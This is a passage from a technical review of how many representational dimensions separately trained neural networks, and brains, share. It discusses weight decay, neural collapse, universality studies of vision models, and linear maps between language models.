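At these solutions, the hidden layer of a network with two weight matrices has a rank dimension of 3, and the hidden layers of a network with three have a rank dimension of 2. The data determine which directions a network keeps, so two networks of the same depth, trained on the same data with the same weight decay, share all 3 or 2 dimensions. The number of dimensions depends on the weight decay and the depth.

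Gradient descent can have a similar effect without any penalty. In the two-weight example, if a and b start equal and small, m grows at the rate 2m(s−m). Starting from m₀, m takes about ln(s/m₀)/(2s) units of time to get halfway to its target s. If m₀ is 0.000001, this takes 2.5 units for a target of 3 and 58 units for a target of 0.1. If training stops after 10 units, the network has learned only its strong directions, so the stopping time acts as a cut-off.

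Balzano and colleagues show this pattern in the second-to-last layer of four networks, including a convolutional network and a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10. Training changed a small portion of the singular values and left the others almost unchanged. They caution that the theory of this bias covers almost exclusively linear networks, although evidence for it in nonlinear networks is widespread.

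### Neural collapse

Training fixes the dimension most strictly in *neural collapse*, which Papyan and colleagues first reported in 2020. Late in the training of a classifier, the last-layer representations of all training images in a class converge on one point. The C class points move to the corners of a regular simplex, where every pair is equally far apart, as in an equilateral triangle for three classes or a regular tetrahedron for four. After centring, these corners span C−1 dimensions. With ten balanced classes, the rank dimension and the participation ratio are both 9, while the manifold dimension is 0 because only ten separate points remain.

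The argument about singular values explains this number, at least for a squared-error loss. The labels can be written as a table with one column per class, in which a 1 marks the correct class. After centring, the table for C balanced classes has C−1 equal singular values, so weight decay either keeps all C−1 directions or removes them all. If some classes are rare, the directions that separate them from each other have smaller singular values, and weight decay removes those directions first.

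Two networks can appear to share dimensions even when their images show unrelated things. Suppose one network has collapsed on ten kinds of animal and another on ten kinds of vehicle, and an analyst pairs the classes arbitrarily, such as cats with trucks. If corresponding rows of the two tables come from paired classes, CCA will find nine perfect correlations, and CKA will be 1 if the classes are balanced. The result will even pass a permutation test, because shuffling the rows breaks up the pairs. Nine shared dimensions between two ten-class networks may therefore reflect only the number of labels.

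In regression, where a network predicts n continuous quantities, the corresponding limit is n dimensions. *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension* (Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues, 2025) explains this limit with a simplified model in which training can set the last-layer features freely. The final weight matrix has n rows, so only n directions of the features affect the predictions. Without weight decay, the features can vary in the other directions without changing the training loss. Even vanishingly small weight decay removes this variation, because it then adds to the loss without improving the predictions.

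Stronger weight decay can reduce the dimension further by removing directions in which the targets vary little. If the penalty on the features is averaged over the training examples, a direction of the targets survives only if its variance exceeds the product of the penalties on the final weights and the features. For example, if the targets have variances of 1, 0.3 and 0.01 along three directions and the penalties are 0.2 and 0.1, the threshold is 0.02 and two directions survive.

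Andriopoulos and colleagues trained small networks to imitate controllers for simulated robots, varied the weight decay and architecture, and estimated the manifold dimension of the last-layer features with TwoNN. The features had a higher dimension than the targets with little or no weight decay, and a lower one with more. On the Halfcheetah task, which has six target variables with an estimated dimension of 5.3, the features of one collapsed network had a dimension of 3.6. On two tasks with two and three target variables, some collapsed features lay along a single curve. The dimension can drop abruptly, as on the Reacher task, where raising the weight decay by 0.0002 could be enough to bring it below that of the targets. These dimensions are low enough that TwoNN's bias in high dimensions matters little.

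A network trained without weight decay can still show this effect. The same researchers produced collapse with dropout and with extra layers, under zero or mild weight decay. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) compares weight decay of 0, 0.00001, 0.0001 and 0.001 on the SGEMM data set. The noise component of the features shrank towards zero even without weight decay. With the strongest weight decay, this happened in earlier layers, and only that setting aligned the features with the weights.

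### Measured changes in rank

Regularisation during training can considerably lower the rank of a language model's weight matrices with little increase in loss. *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) trains a LLaMA model with 257 million parameters using a variant of weight decay that acts on singular values. Compared with no penalty, a penalty strength of 0.7 reduced the mean effective rank of the weight matrices by a factor of 2.17 and raised validation loss by 1.1%. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* reports that increasing ordinary weight decay also lowers rank, until too much makes the weights collapse altogether. Moderate settings could perform better than none.

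The scale of the initial weights can also limit the dimension, even when the data and the weight decay stay the same. Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues (2025), in *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization*, study networks with one hidden layer and weight decay. In one example, they show that training from small initial weights can end at a solution that fits the data with the fewest active units, although its weights are not the smallest possible. The rank of the hidden layer cannot exceed the number of active units.

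*Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (Xu, 2025) seems to contradict the pattern. Xu trained small transformers of three sizes on arithmetic modulo 97, with five weight decay settings from 0.1 to 1. For each weight matrix, Xu subtracted the initial values from the final ones and counted the singular directions needed to hold 90% of the squared norm of the change. The average count was between 44% and 52% of full rank, and stronger weight decay did not lower it.

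However, this measurement could miss a low-rank solution. In the runs whose length Xu gives, weight decay alone would have shrunk the initial weights to below 1% of their size. The change in the weights therefore contains almost the whole initial matrix with its sign reversed, and that matrix is random and full-rank. A square matrix of random numbers needs about 51% of its singular directions to hold 90% of its squared norm, and 77% to hold 99%. For the change in the weights, Xu found 44–52% and 77–80%.

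Truncating the weight changes to rank 64 also removed most of the accuracy, especially under strong weight decay. But this test has the same weakness, because it leaves part of the initial randomness in the weights. Truncating the final weight matrices would be a better test.

### The same subspace with different distances

Two networks can share every direction and still represent the same inputs at different distances from each other. Shi and colleagues prove this for a *linear autoencoder*, a network in which a matrix E compresses each input x into a few hidden units and a matrix W reconstructs the input from them. If V is any invertible matrix, replacing E with VE and W with WV⁻¹ leaves every reconstruction unchanged. The reconstruction error therefore cannot determine V, however much data the network is trained on.

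The best reconstruction uses the leading principal components of the data, so the hidden units have the same column space in every run that reaches the lowest possible error on the same sample. This part of Theorem 2 matters most for counting dimensions, because CCA between two such runs would give a perfect correlation in every direction. The number of directions equals the number of hidden units, provided that the data have at least that many dimensions.

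The distances depend on the matrix Ω = VᵀV, and without weight decay the initial weights determine its eigenvalues. Under *gradient flow*, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the matrix C = EEᵀ − WᵀW stays constant throughout training. If c is an eigenvalue of the initial C, Ω ends up with the eigenvalue

f(c) = (c + √(c² + 4))/2.

The case of a single hidden unit shows why. At the best solution, multiplying its encoder weights by v and dividing its decoder weights by v makes their squared lengths differ by v² − 1/v². This difference must equal its initial value, c, and solving for v² gives the formula.

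Suppose the data vary equally in two directions, and one run starts with eigenvalues of 1.5 and −1.5 while another starts with both at zero. The first run doubles the variance along one direction and halves it along the other. The second leaves both unchanged. Both representations have rank 2, and both canonical correlations between them are 1. But their participation ratios are 1.5 and 2, and their CKA is 0.86.

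More training data will not bring the CKA to 1. Theorem 2 bounds the probability that two independently initialized runs reach a CKA close to 1, and the bound does not depend on the training samples. Weight decay solves the problem because, as with a and b earlier, it penalizes an unequal split between encoder and decoder. All the best solutions on one sample then have the same Ω, so every distance is the same in all of them.

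Shi and colleagues registered their predictions before running the experiments. In linear autoencoders trained without weight decay from ordinary starting weights, none of 48 pairs of runs met their criteria for agreement on distances, neighbours or CKA at any finite sample size. With weight decay, agreement on these measures was reliable from 4,096 samples upwards. Agreement on the subspace was reliable at those sizes under every training procedure.

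They then trained image classifiers on 25,000 or 250,000 images from CIFAR-5m and compared nine coordinates that feed the final linear layer. These networks do not meet the assumptions of the theorem, and the results were mixed:

| Expectation from the theory | Result in trained networks |
|---|---|
| Weight decay makes distances agree | Held in 96 of 96 pairs with 250,000 images |
| Without weight decay, an unbalanced final layer adds to the disagreement | Held under gradient flow, by 0.54 and 0.59 standard deviations at the two sample sizes |
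| Without weight decay, agreement on neighbours is unreliable | Failed with 250,000 images, where 96 of 96 pairs agreed |
| With momentum, small initial weights work about as well as weight decay | Failed |
| Under gradient flow, balanced or small initial weights make distances agree reliably | Reached in one of four combinations of starting weights and sample size |

Momentum carries part of each training step into the next, so it can unbalance even layers that start out balanced. The experiments support the role of weight decay much better than they support the predictions about initial weights.

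In the linear autoencoder, the chosen width sets the dimension, the data determine the subspace, and the initial weights or weight decay set the distances within it. If adding weight decay raises the CKA between two networks, the increase doesn't necessarily mean that they share more directions.

### Networks with a common ancestor

Networks may also resemble each other because they began as the same network. This matters for the boldest recent claim about shared dimension. Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, argue that networks of the same architecture converge on a common low-dimensional subspace of weights, largely regardless of their data and initialisation. In the simplest version, their method handles each layer separately:

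1. Stack the layer's weight matrices from all the models.
2. Subtract the mean of each column, taken over all the models and rows.
3. Run principal component analysis on the rows and keep the leading directions.
4. Replace each model's matrix with its projection onto those directions, plus the mean.

They applied this to about 500 vision transformers from a public repository, leaving out the first and last layers. A 16-dimensional subspace preserved most of the accuracy, which fell from 94.4% to 94.1% on familiar tasks and from 91.3% to 87.8% for five models they had not used to build the subspace.

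The paper describes these transformers as having varied initialisations. But many names in its model list begin with "vit-base-patch16-224-finetuned", which indicates that those models were fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. The 500 Mistral models are small sets of adjustments to a single base model, and the 50 LLaMA models are fine-tuned versions of LLaMA3-8B.

If every model starts from base weights B and changes them slightly, the stack contains near-copies of B, and its leading directions are mostly those of B. Subtracting one mean per column does not remove B. That would require a separate mean for every weight, and step 4 would then add B back with the means. High accuracy after reconstruction is therefore good evidence that fine-tuned models stay close to their base, but it does little to show that separately trained models converge.

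Kaushik and colleagues also tested nine ResNet-50 image classifiers trained from scratch on different data sets, including photographs, faces, medical scans and digits. They rebuilt the convolutional layers of each target model from directions found in the other eight. Average accuracy over five targets fell from 81.0% to 77.9% when the directions explained 80% of the variance, and to 56.7% when they explained 60%.

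Common ancestry cannot explain this result, but the filter size limits what it can show. The method treats each spatial filter as one row, so a 3 × 3 filter allows at most nine directions. In a standard ResNet-50, 36 of the 52 layers involved have 1 × 1 filters, each a single number that one direction reproduces exactly, so the test is informative only for the 16 layers with 3 × 3 filters. The result suggests that 3 × 3 filters learned from very different images use similar spatial patterns, which is a much weaker claim than that whole weight matrices converge.

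The most relevant test of whole matrices used 20 networks that generate 3D shapes, each trained from scratch on a different shape. Reconstructing the matrices from the directions that explained 95% of the variance mostly preserved the shapes, although the average error against the true shape rose from 0.051 to 0.087. A 95% threshold does not guarantee a small subspace. The order of the units is arbitrary in separately trained networks, so explaining 95% of the variance in their pooled matrices may require many directions.

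Even a universal weight subspace would not determine the dimension of the activations. A rank-1 weight matrix reduces each input to one number, t. If each of 100 units has its own threshold b, and outputs t−b when t exceeds b and zero otherwise, their outputs can span 100 linear directions. Conversely, a full-rank weight matrix produces outputs that vary along only a few directions if its inputs do. Finding out what networks represent in common about their inputs therefore requires measuring their responses to those inputs.

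### Whether such a dimension is real

A dimension can reasonably be called real even if weight decay produced it, because the trained network has no other directions to work with. Andriopoulos and colleagues prove that a smooth map from lower-dimensional features cannot reach every point on a higher-dimensional target manifold. In their experiments, networks whose features had fewer dimensions than the targets made larger errors on new data. Someone who wants to compress a network, edit it or predict where it will fail needs to know the dimension it has, whatever the cause.

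Researchers often take a small shared subspace as a sign that the data, or even the world, have only a few important factors. The number of shared directions is poor evidence for that if halving the weight decay would double it. The number would then depend on a setting chosen by the person who trained the network, much as other counts depend on a penalty chosen by the analyst.

Both positions are right about the claims they address, but the second matters more for claims that networks converge, because these are usually claims about the data. The second position applies more to the number of directions than to the directions themselves. In the linear example, weight decay set the threshold, but the data ranked the directions. Two networks that keep the same ten directions out of a thousand may therefore have found the ten strongest patterns in the data, even if a different weight decay would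 have left them with thirty.

### An experiment to separate the causes

To separate the causes, researchers would have to train networks in two series and measure the shared dimension in the same way throughout:

1. Keep the data fixed and vary the weight decay over several orders of magnitude, with several random seeds at each setting.
2. Keep the training procedure fixed and vary the data, again with several seeds for each data set.

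The two-matrix linear network shows why both series are necessary. Suppose one data set gives a target with twenty singular values of 1 and the rest at 0.0001, and another gives singular values of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Two fully trained networks would share the following numbers of directions:

| Weight decay | Twenty strong directions | Gradual decline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 20 | 3 |
| 0.03 | 20 | 33 |
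| 0.003 | 20 | 333 |

Using only a weight decay of 0.03 would give dimensions of 20 and 33, but we couldn't tell from them that one is due to the data and the other to the weight decay. Varying only the weight decay on the first data set would give a stable 20, which could be due to the data or to something else that stayed fixed, such as the width of a layer. If the dimension changes with the data but not with the weight decay, the data are the better explanation.

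All the networks in the experiment must train until their dimension stops changing, since gradient descent can take far longer to learn weak directions than strong ones. The researchers should report training and test losses, because networks with very strong weight decay may share few directions only because they have learned little. With classifiers, they should vary the number of classes, C, while keeping the images the same. If the shared dimension follows C−1, it comes from the labels rather than the images. They should start every network from new random weights so that shared starting weights cannot contribute to the shared dimension.

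None of the studies above runs both series and measures a dimension shared by separate networks. Andriopoulos and colleagues come closest, since they vary weight decay on several data sets, but they measure the dimension of one network at a time. Shi and colleagues compare pairs of networks under different training procedures, but they fix the number of coordinates at nine and measure agreement on distances and neighbours. The two designs could be combined by training networks from several seeds at each weight decay and running CCA between their last layers on held-out inputs. This would take fairly little compute on the five robot tasks that use joint measurements instead of images as inputs, because the networks have three layers and the data sets have at most 20,000 examples.

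## Results from vision networks

Published estimates of the dimension of the representations that vision networks share range from fewer than ten to thousands. The lowest comes from a test of similarity to the brain, and the highest from comparisons that involve brain scans. Neither comes from counting the directions that two separately trained networks have in common.

### Layers of one small network

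An early use of the ENSD, the soft count that weights shared directions by their variance, was to compare layers within a network. In 2024 Giaffar and colleagues trained a small convolutional network called TinyTen to classify CIFAR-10 images. They computed the ENSD between every pair of layers and averaged the results over six random initialisations. They didn't compare the six networks with each other, so the results don't measure what separate networks share.

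The participation ratio rose and then fell with depth, as did the ENSD between neighbouring layers. The values appear only in a plot, on a scale from about 20 to 140. CKA stayed nearly level and close to its maximum, then dropped towards the output. Because the ENSD is CKA multiplied by the geometric mean of the two participation ratios, most of the ENSD's rise and fall must come from changes in the dimension of the layers. One would expect the dimension to drop near the output of a ten-class network, where full neural collapse would leave nine dimensions.

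### Fifty dimensions from each of 162 models

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, made a much larger comparison. Their 162 models included 99 convolutional networks and 51 transformers. Some had learned to classify images, some to match images with captions, and some to solve tasks that need no labels. One had random weights. Every model received the same 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object, and the researchers recorded the layer before the output. They then scored each model's dimensions in five steps:

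1. Build a table of similarities between images. Two images whose activations are a distance d apart get the similarity exp(−d²/2σ²). The best σ was usually 0.4 to 0.5 times the median distance, so a typical pair scores only about 0.04 to 0.14 and the table mostly records which images are close neighbours.
2. Approximate the table by WWᵀ, where W has 50 columns and no negative entries. Each column is a "dimension" that lists how strongly every image belongs to it. One column might have high values for food, for example.
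3. Match the 50 columns of one model one-to-one with the 50 columns of another, choosing the pairs that give the largest total squared cosine.
4. Shuffle the images of the second model 1,000 times and repeat the matching. If a is the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores, a real score s becomes (s−a)/(1−a), or zero if s is below a.
5. Average these adjusted scores over all the other models. The result is the dimension's *universality*.

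The 8,100 dimensions had universality scores from 0.0003 to 0.54. To find out how high a score could be, Mahner and colleagues repeated the factorisation of each model from different random starts and compared the results. The median agreement was 0.84, and the best universality score was 64% of that ceiling. They note that retraining the models as well would probably lower the ceiling.

An average of 0.54 could mean that the dimension reappears almost perfectly in about half the models, or that it reappears in all of them with a cosine of roughly 0.73.

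One-to-one matching, like the pairing of single units, can miss agreement between subspaces. If one model has a dimension for animals and another splits it equally into birds and mammals, each part has a squared cosine of only 0.5 with the animal dimension, although their sum reproduces it exactly. Mahner and colleagues considered a score that would allow such sums, but chose matching because they wanted to know whether individual dimensions recur. Universality may therefore understate how much of a subspace two models share.

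### Why 50 is not an estimate

The researchers chose to use 50 dimensions per model, so 50 isn't an estimate of how many dimensions the models share. They repeated the analysis with 10, 30, 100 and 200 dimensions per model. The ranking of models by average universality correlated at 0.93 or more with the ranking at 50 dimensions, except when they used 200. This supports the ranking, but it doesn't show how many dimensions the models share, because a ranking can be stable at any number of dimensions.

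It is tempting to multiply 50 by the average universality of 0.196 and conclude that a typical pair of models shares about ten dimensions. The baselines show why this would be a mistake:

| Dimensions scored | Compared with | Mean universality | Multiplied by 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained models | Trained models | 0.196 | 9.8 |
| Untrained networks | Untrained networks | 0.223 | 11 |
| Untrained networks | Trained models | 0.047 | 2.4 |
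| Image pixels | Trained models | 0.031 | 1.6 |
| Random noise | Trained models | 0.030 | 1.5 |

Universality scores are slightly higher among untrained networks than among trained ones. Untrained networks apply similar operations to the same photographs, which is enough to produce common dimensions, so a high score alone is not evidence of learning. The 0.047 in the third row is better evidence, because it shows that the dimensions common to trained models are mostly different from those that untrained networks produce.

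Trained networks with higher universality better predicted recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a late stage of visual processing. The correlation between universality and prediction accuracy was 0.74 among trained networks and 0.06 among untrained ones.

Mahner and colleagues attribute the noise score of 0.03 to the roughly 5% of comparisons that pass the threshold by chance. Something else probably raises the score too, because those comparisons would have to average 0.6 to produce it alone, and none of the 8,100 dimensions has a universality that high. It is safest to treat 0.03 as the practical zero of the scale.

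### What the recurring dimensions contain

When a dimension had high universality, people who looked at its 64 top images could usually say what the images had in common. They found no clear pattern in 4% of the high-universality dimensions, compared with 78% of the low-universality ones. Of the high-universality dimensions, 80% reflected a recognisable kind of object or concept, sometimes together with a visual property such as colour. The choice of photographs probably contributed to this result, because having 12 pictures of each kind of object makes it easier to find dimensions that group images by kind.

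A model's universal dimensions, which it has in common with other models, mattered no more than its idiosyncratic ones for reconstructing its similarities. The researchers removed each dimension in turn and measured how much less of the similarity table the remaining 49 explained. The correlation between this loss and universality was 0.01 across all dimensions, and the median correlation within a model was 0.08.

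Neither accuracy on ImageNet nor the number of parameters predicted a model's universality, and architecture had no significant effect. Mahner and colleagues reasonably conclude that no single design choice accounts for universality, but the training task may still affect it. They examined 25 networks that shared an architecture and training images but were each trained on a different task. Groups of these networks averaged between 0.05 and 0.12, far below the median of 0.22 for the full set, and networks trained on tasks such as recognising objects scored higher than those trained on tasks such as removing noise. Other comparisons were too small to exclude large effects. For example, among ten networks trained without labels, those that learned by contrasting images scored 1.76 standard deviations higher than the rest, but the difference wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests.

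### Predicting the principal components of other networks

Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, scored principal components instead of non-negative dimensions. They used four sets of networks:

| Set | Networks | Components scored |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, different random starts | 20 | 36,596 |
| Different architectures, all trained to classify ImageNet | 19 | 149,743 |
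| ResNet-50, different training tasks | 9 | 43,132 |
| ResNet-18, untrained | 20 | 9,413 |

For each channel of each layer, they kept only the largest response in the image, which discards information about position. They found the principal components of each layer from 72,128 photographs of everyday scenes and kept all the components. They used another 872 photographs for scoring.

Chen and Bonner scored each component by predicting it from all the sampled layers of another network in the same set, using ridge regression with five-fold cross-validation on the 872 photographs. They defined the component's universality as the median correlation between predicted and true responses across the other networks. Unlike the matching of non-negative dimensions, this method does not lower a component's score for being spread over many units or several layers of the other network.

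The scores covered the whole range from 0 to 1, with most components near 0. Chen and Bonner described the highly universal components as "a relatively small subset", but they set no cut-off and gave no count, so their results don't determine how many dimensions are universal. Untrained networks also had some highly universal components, though human brain activity predicted these much less well than it predicted the universal components of trained networks.

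The figure of fewer than ten comes from a later step, in which the researchers reduced each network to its ten or five most universal components and compared it again with the human visual cortex. They used representational similarity analysis, which lists how dissimilar every pair of images is in the network and in the brain, then correlates the two lists. In all three trained sets, the average similarity rose slightly after the reduction. A few components are therefore enough to reach the original score on this test, but the networks may share others that barely affect it.

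The two studies seem to disagree about whether universal dimensions are also the largest. Chen and Bonner found that universal components tend to have the most variance, but the other study found no relation between universality and importance among its non-negative dimensions. The difference in methods probably explains this. Principal component analysis puts as much variance as possible into the first few directions. Non-negative factorisation of a table of close neighbours tends to divide the images into groups, which spreads importance more evenly.

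### The cross-validated spectrum

Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2025), in *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*, set out to measure shared variance at every rank instead of reducing it to one score. They used the same collection of brain scans as Chen and Bonner, in which each person saw about 10,000 natural images, most of them more than once. An ordinary spectrum would mix responses to the images with measurement noise, and its eigenvalues can never be negative, so noise alone looks like variance in every direction. The *cross-validated spectrum* avoids this:

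1. Take two tables of responses to the same images, either from two viewings by one person or from two different people.
2. On a training set of images, compute the cross-covariance between the tables and its singular value decomposition. This gives pairs of directions, one from each table, ordered by how much they vary together.
3. Project the responses to new images onto each pair of directions, and compute the covariance between the two projections.
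4. Average the covariances over eight splits of the images, and over groups of neighbouring ranks that become wider as the rank increases.

Like held-out correlations, these covariances average zero when nothing is shared. A test with 5,000 shuffles of the images confirmed this. The real spectrum was about ten times the upper limits of the shuffled spectra.

Within one person, the spectrum followed a power law over nearly four orders of magnitude, from the first direction to several thousand, with variance falling roughly as 1/rank^1.6. Between two people, the exponent was about 1.5, but the spectrum covered only slightly more than two orders of magnitude, so this comparison supports hundreds of shared directions, not thousands. Only 766 images were available for the comparison, and with eight splits, about 670 of them were used for training. The number of training images also limits how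 many directions the method can find.

Gauthaman and colleagues then divided the covariance between two people at each rank by the geometric mean of their own variances at that rank. The ratio was high over many ranks, though it gradually declined. It works like a correlation, except that each person's variances come from a separate decomposition, so they may not be measured along exactly the same directions as the covariance.

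The number of shared dimensions detected depends heavily on the alignment step. When the researchers matched brains by anatomy alone, without rotating one person's responses onto the other's, they could detect only about ten.

Shen, Conwell and Bonner (2024), in *High-dimensional alignment of neural networks and visual cortex*, applied the same decomposition to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and the visual cortex of people in the same collection. They correlated the paired directions on new images and found shared structure across thousands of dimensions. Early visual areas shared more dimensions with the network than later ones did. This short conference paper covers a single network. It gives its results as plots and describes no shuffling test, so the point where the correlations become indistinguishable from noise is uncertain.

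The range over which each comparison found shared structure depends heavily on the number of images and on the alignment:

| Comparison | Images | Shared directions detected |
|---|---|---|
| Two viewings by one person | About 10,000 | Thousands |
| ResNet-50 and one person | About 10,000 | Thousands |
| Two people, after rotation | 766 | Hundreds |
| Two people, matched by anatomy | 766 | About ten |

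Gauthaman and colleagues found that estimates near the upper end of the spectrum became much more reliable as they added images. They concluded that a finite estimate of the dimension of visual cortex probably reflects the data set, which fits the rule that a power-law spectrum has no single dimension. They acknowledged that other heavy-tailed curves might fit, and that a nonlinear method might find fewer shared coordinates.

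### How "few" and "thousands" can both be right

Bonner is a co-author of all four papers on universal or high-dimensional vision discussed here, so the figures don't come from rival camps. Much of the difference comes from the weight that each method gives to weak directions. Suppose two systems share exactly 5,000 directions, and the shared variance falls as 1/rank^1.5, much as it does between two people. Different rules would then give these counts:

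| Rule | Directions counted |
|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 5.6 |
| Enough directions for 90% of the shared variance | 49 |
| Every direction with at least 0.01% of the largest variance | 464 |
| Enough directions for 99% of the shared variance | 1,365 |
| Every shared direction | 5,000 |

Removing all but the first five directions would discard 32% of the variance, but CKA between the reduced and full representations would still be 0.993 because CKA depends on squared variances. Similarly, Gauthaman and colleagues found that a conventional version of representational similarity analysis effectively responds to only a handful of dimensions and can't distinguish low-dimensional representations from high-dimensional ones. This helps explain why networks reduced to five or ten components matched the brain as well as before.

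The number of images also affects which components seem universal. Chen and Bonner used about 698 training images in each regression, while a ResNet-18 contributed about 1,830 components. If two networks of 2,000 units were identical, with a variance that fell as 1/rank², the 100th component would have a universality close to 1, by the standard theory of regression with more units than examples. The 500th would score at most about 0.68, the 1,000th about 0.23 and the 2,000th about 0.06. Most of the weakest components would therefore seem idiosyncratic, although the networks share them all. With more than 2,000 training images, every component would score 1.

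Many of the low scores may be correct, since real networks are not identical, but 872 images are too few to establish this. The researchers repeated their analysis with unpenalised regression and with one-to-one matching of units and found the same pattern, but both checks used the same photographs. They were limited to 872 images because only those had been shown to all eight people in the brain scans. A comparison between networks doesn't need brain scans and could use the other 72,128 photographs.

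Discarding position also lowers the number of shared dimensions. When Shen and colleagues reduced the spatial dimensions of their ResNet-50, the structure it shared with early visual areas dropped substantially, while the structure it shared with later areas hardly changed. Reducing the channels had the opposite effect. Chen and Bonner took the largest response over the whole image, which removes nearly all the spatial dimensions before the comparison.

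Gauthaman and colleagues average over groups of ranks because noise makes weak directions hard to detect one at a time. If each direction has a true covariance of only 0.3 standard errors, it is hard to distinguish any one of them from zero. The average of 100 such directions is three of its own standard errors above zero, provided that their errors are independent. Averaging makes the method sensitive, but it doesn't show how many directions in a group are shared. A group of 1,000 ranks can have a clearly positive average even if only 300 of its directions are shared. A spectrum that stays above zero up to rank 5,000 therefore shows that some shared variance exists at those ranks, but doesn't prove that there are 5,000 shared directions.

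Whether to count weak but reproducible directions depends on the purpose of the estimate. A few strong directions may be enough to predict which images two systems treat as similar, but an estimate of the information available to both should include the weak ones. The evidence supports thousands of dimensions when weak directions are included, but only for brains and for one network compared with brains.

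These studies have not measured how many directions two separately trained vision networks share. The cross-validated spectrum suits artificial networks better than brains, because the networks usually give the same response to an image every time and can process any number of images. Researchers could apply it to pairs of networks trained from different random starts, keeping position information, and increase the number of images from 1,000 to 100,000 to see whether the last detectable rank keeps rising. They should also run this test on pairs of untrained networks.

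## Results from language networks and vision-language pairs

Several studies from 2026 show that the representations of different language models are similar enough for a linear map to carry information from one model to another. Most give a rank or a number of components, but the researchers usually chose that number themselves. Gabriel and colleagues made one of the few attempts to estimate it from the data, in a comparison of five small language models, but the plateau they found came from the 128 inputs used for fitting.

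### Maps with a chosen rank

A low-rank map can move a behaviour from one language model to another. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain this with what they call the Master Key Hypothesis. It holds that a capability, such as step-by-step reasoning, corresponds to a direction in a low-dimensional subspace, and that a linear map can translate this direction into another model. Their method treats each layer separately:

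1. Run n prompts through two versions of a source model, one with the capability and one without. The average difference between their activations at the last token is one way to define the capability's direction.
2. Run the prompts through the weaker source version and the target model, and keep the k leading singular directions of each activation matrix.
3. Fit a k-by-k matrix that predicts the target's coordinates from the source's by least squares.
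4. Pass the capability's direction through this map, and add the result to the target's activations while it generates text.

Moving a direction for mathematical reasoning from Qwen3-4B-Base to Qwen3-14B-Base raised the larger model's accuracy on AGIEval Math from 61.1% to 71.3%. The post-trained version of the larger model scored 67.8%.

Balasubramanian and colleagues chose the rank k by a grid search for the best performance on a development set. They used far fewer prompts than the layers have units, so k cannot exceed the number of prompts, n. If k equals n, the map will normally fit the target's activations perfectly, even if the two models have nothing in common. The improvement on new problems is much better evidence of shared structure than the fit, but it comes from sending a single direction through the map at each layer, so it doesn't show how many other directions would transfer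 equally well.

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, tested whether one model's output layer can decode another model's activations. They used SVCCA to compare eight pairs of instruction-tuned language models and fixed the number of components at 64 in advance, so the analysis could find at most 64 shared directions. For text generation, they fitted affine maps of unrestricted rank between the last hidden layers, using 4,000 examples and a ridge penalty of 0.0001.

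Some tests of shared representations need very few dimensions. In one, a linear classifier trained on one embedding model was given mapped embeddings from another. On DBpedia, which has 14 topics, this lowered accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points in four pairs of models. But a linear classifier with 14 classes depends on at most 13 directions, so the result would be the same if the models shared only those 13. The multiple-choice test MMLU needs even fewer, because three directions are enough to choose between four letters. On 100 MMLU questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 70% with its own output layer and 68% through Llama3-8B's.

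Generating free text is more demanding because the output layer has to choose from a whole vocabulary at every step. Only some of the 34 pairs that Gorbett and Jana tried produced coherent text. Quality correlated at 0.90 with the rate at which the two models' tokens matched exactly, and it was lower whenever the source model had fewer than 4 billion parameters. The correlation with token matching suggests that much of what the last layers share concerns which token comes next. However, coherent text doesn't show how many dimensions the models share, since a map could lose many weak directions without visibly harming the output.

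Pandolfo, Grimaldi and colleagues (2026), in *SEMASIA*, used a more informative design in which they varied the rank and plotted the result. Their collection holds activations from 1,697 pretrained vision models, taken just before the output layer. For selected pairs of models on CIFAR-10 images, they compared three kinds of map, including CCA, while varying K, the number of components the map retains. They plotted classification accuracy and the error in reconstructing the second model's activations against K.

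A plateau in the accuracy curve may reflect only the ten classes of CIFAR-10, which nine directions can separate. Reconstruction error is more useful for estimating a shared dimension because it can keep falling as long as further directions carry variance in one model that can be predicted from the other, though it gives little weight to low-variance directions. A similar sweep for language models should therefore report reconstruction error on held-out text and be repeated with more text to check whether the curve flattens at the same point.

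### A consensus subspace in 44 encoders

*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* comes closer to a sweep of this kind for language models. The study compared 25 vision transformers and 19 language models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, OLMo and Bloomz families, using photographs and their captions from the Flickr30k collection. The researchers averaged each language model's activations over the tokens of a caption. They reduced every model's activations to the same number of principal components, d, and whitened them. They then fitted one rotation per pair of models on 10,000 photograph–caption pairs and tested it on another 10,000.

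The main score compares displacements, where a displacement is the difference between the representations of two inputs. After the rotation, the score is the cosine between the two inputs' displacement in one model and their displacement in the other. It was near zero for randomly initialised networks.

This score can be turned into a rough count of shared directions, although the paper does not do so. Whitening followed by the best rotation is CCA, and all d directions then have equal variance. The average cosine between displacements is therefore roughly the average canonical correlation on held-out inputs. The paper's simulations support this reading. When the researchers gave two whitened tables of 64 dimensions a known correlation, the score recovered it with an average error of −0.004. Multiplying the score by d gives the sum of the correlations, a soft count:

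| Models compared | 20 components: score and count | 100 components | 500 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 0.84, 17 | 0.84, 84 | 0.73, 365 |
| Two vision models | 0.69, 14 | 0.61, 61 | 0.45, 225 |
| One of each | 0.43, 9 | 0.32, 32 | 0.31, 155 |

The counts of shared directions grow almost as fast as d, the number of components kept. Raising d 25-fold, from 20 to 500, multiplies the counts by between 16 and 22. For a pair of language models, each component added between 100 and 500 raises the count by about 0.7 on average, so there is no sign that the shared directions run out at 500.

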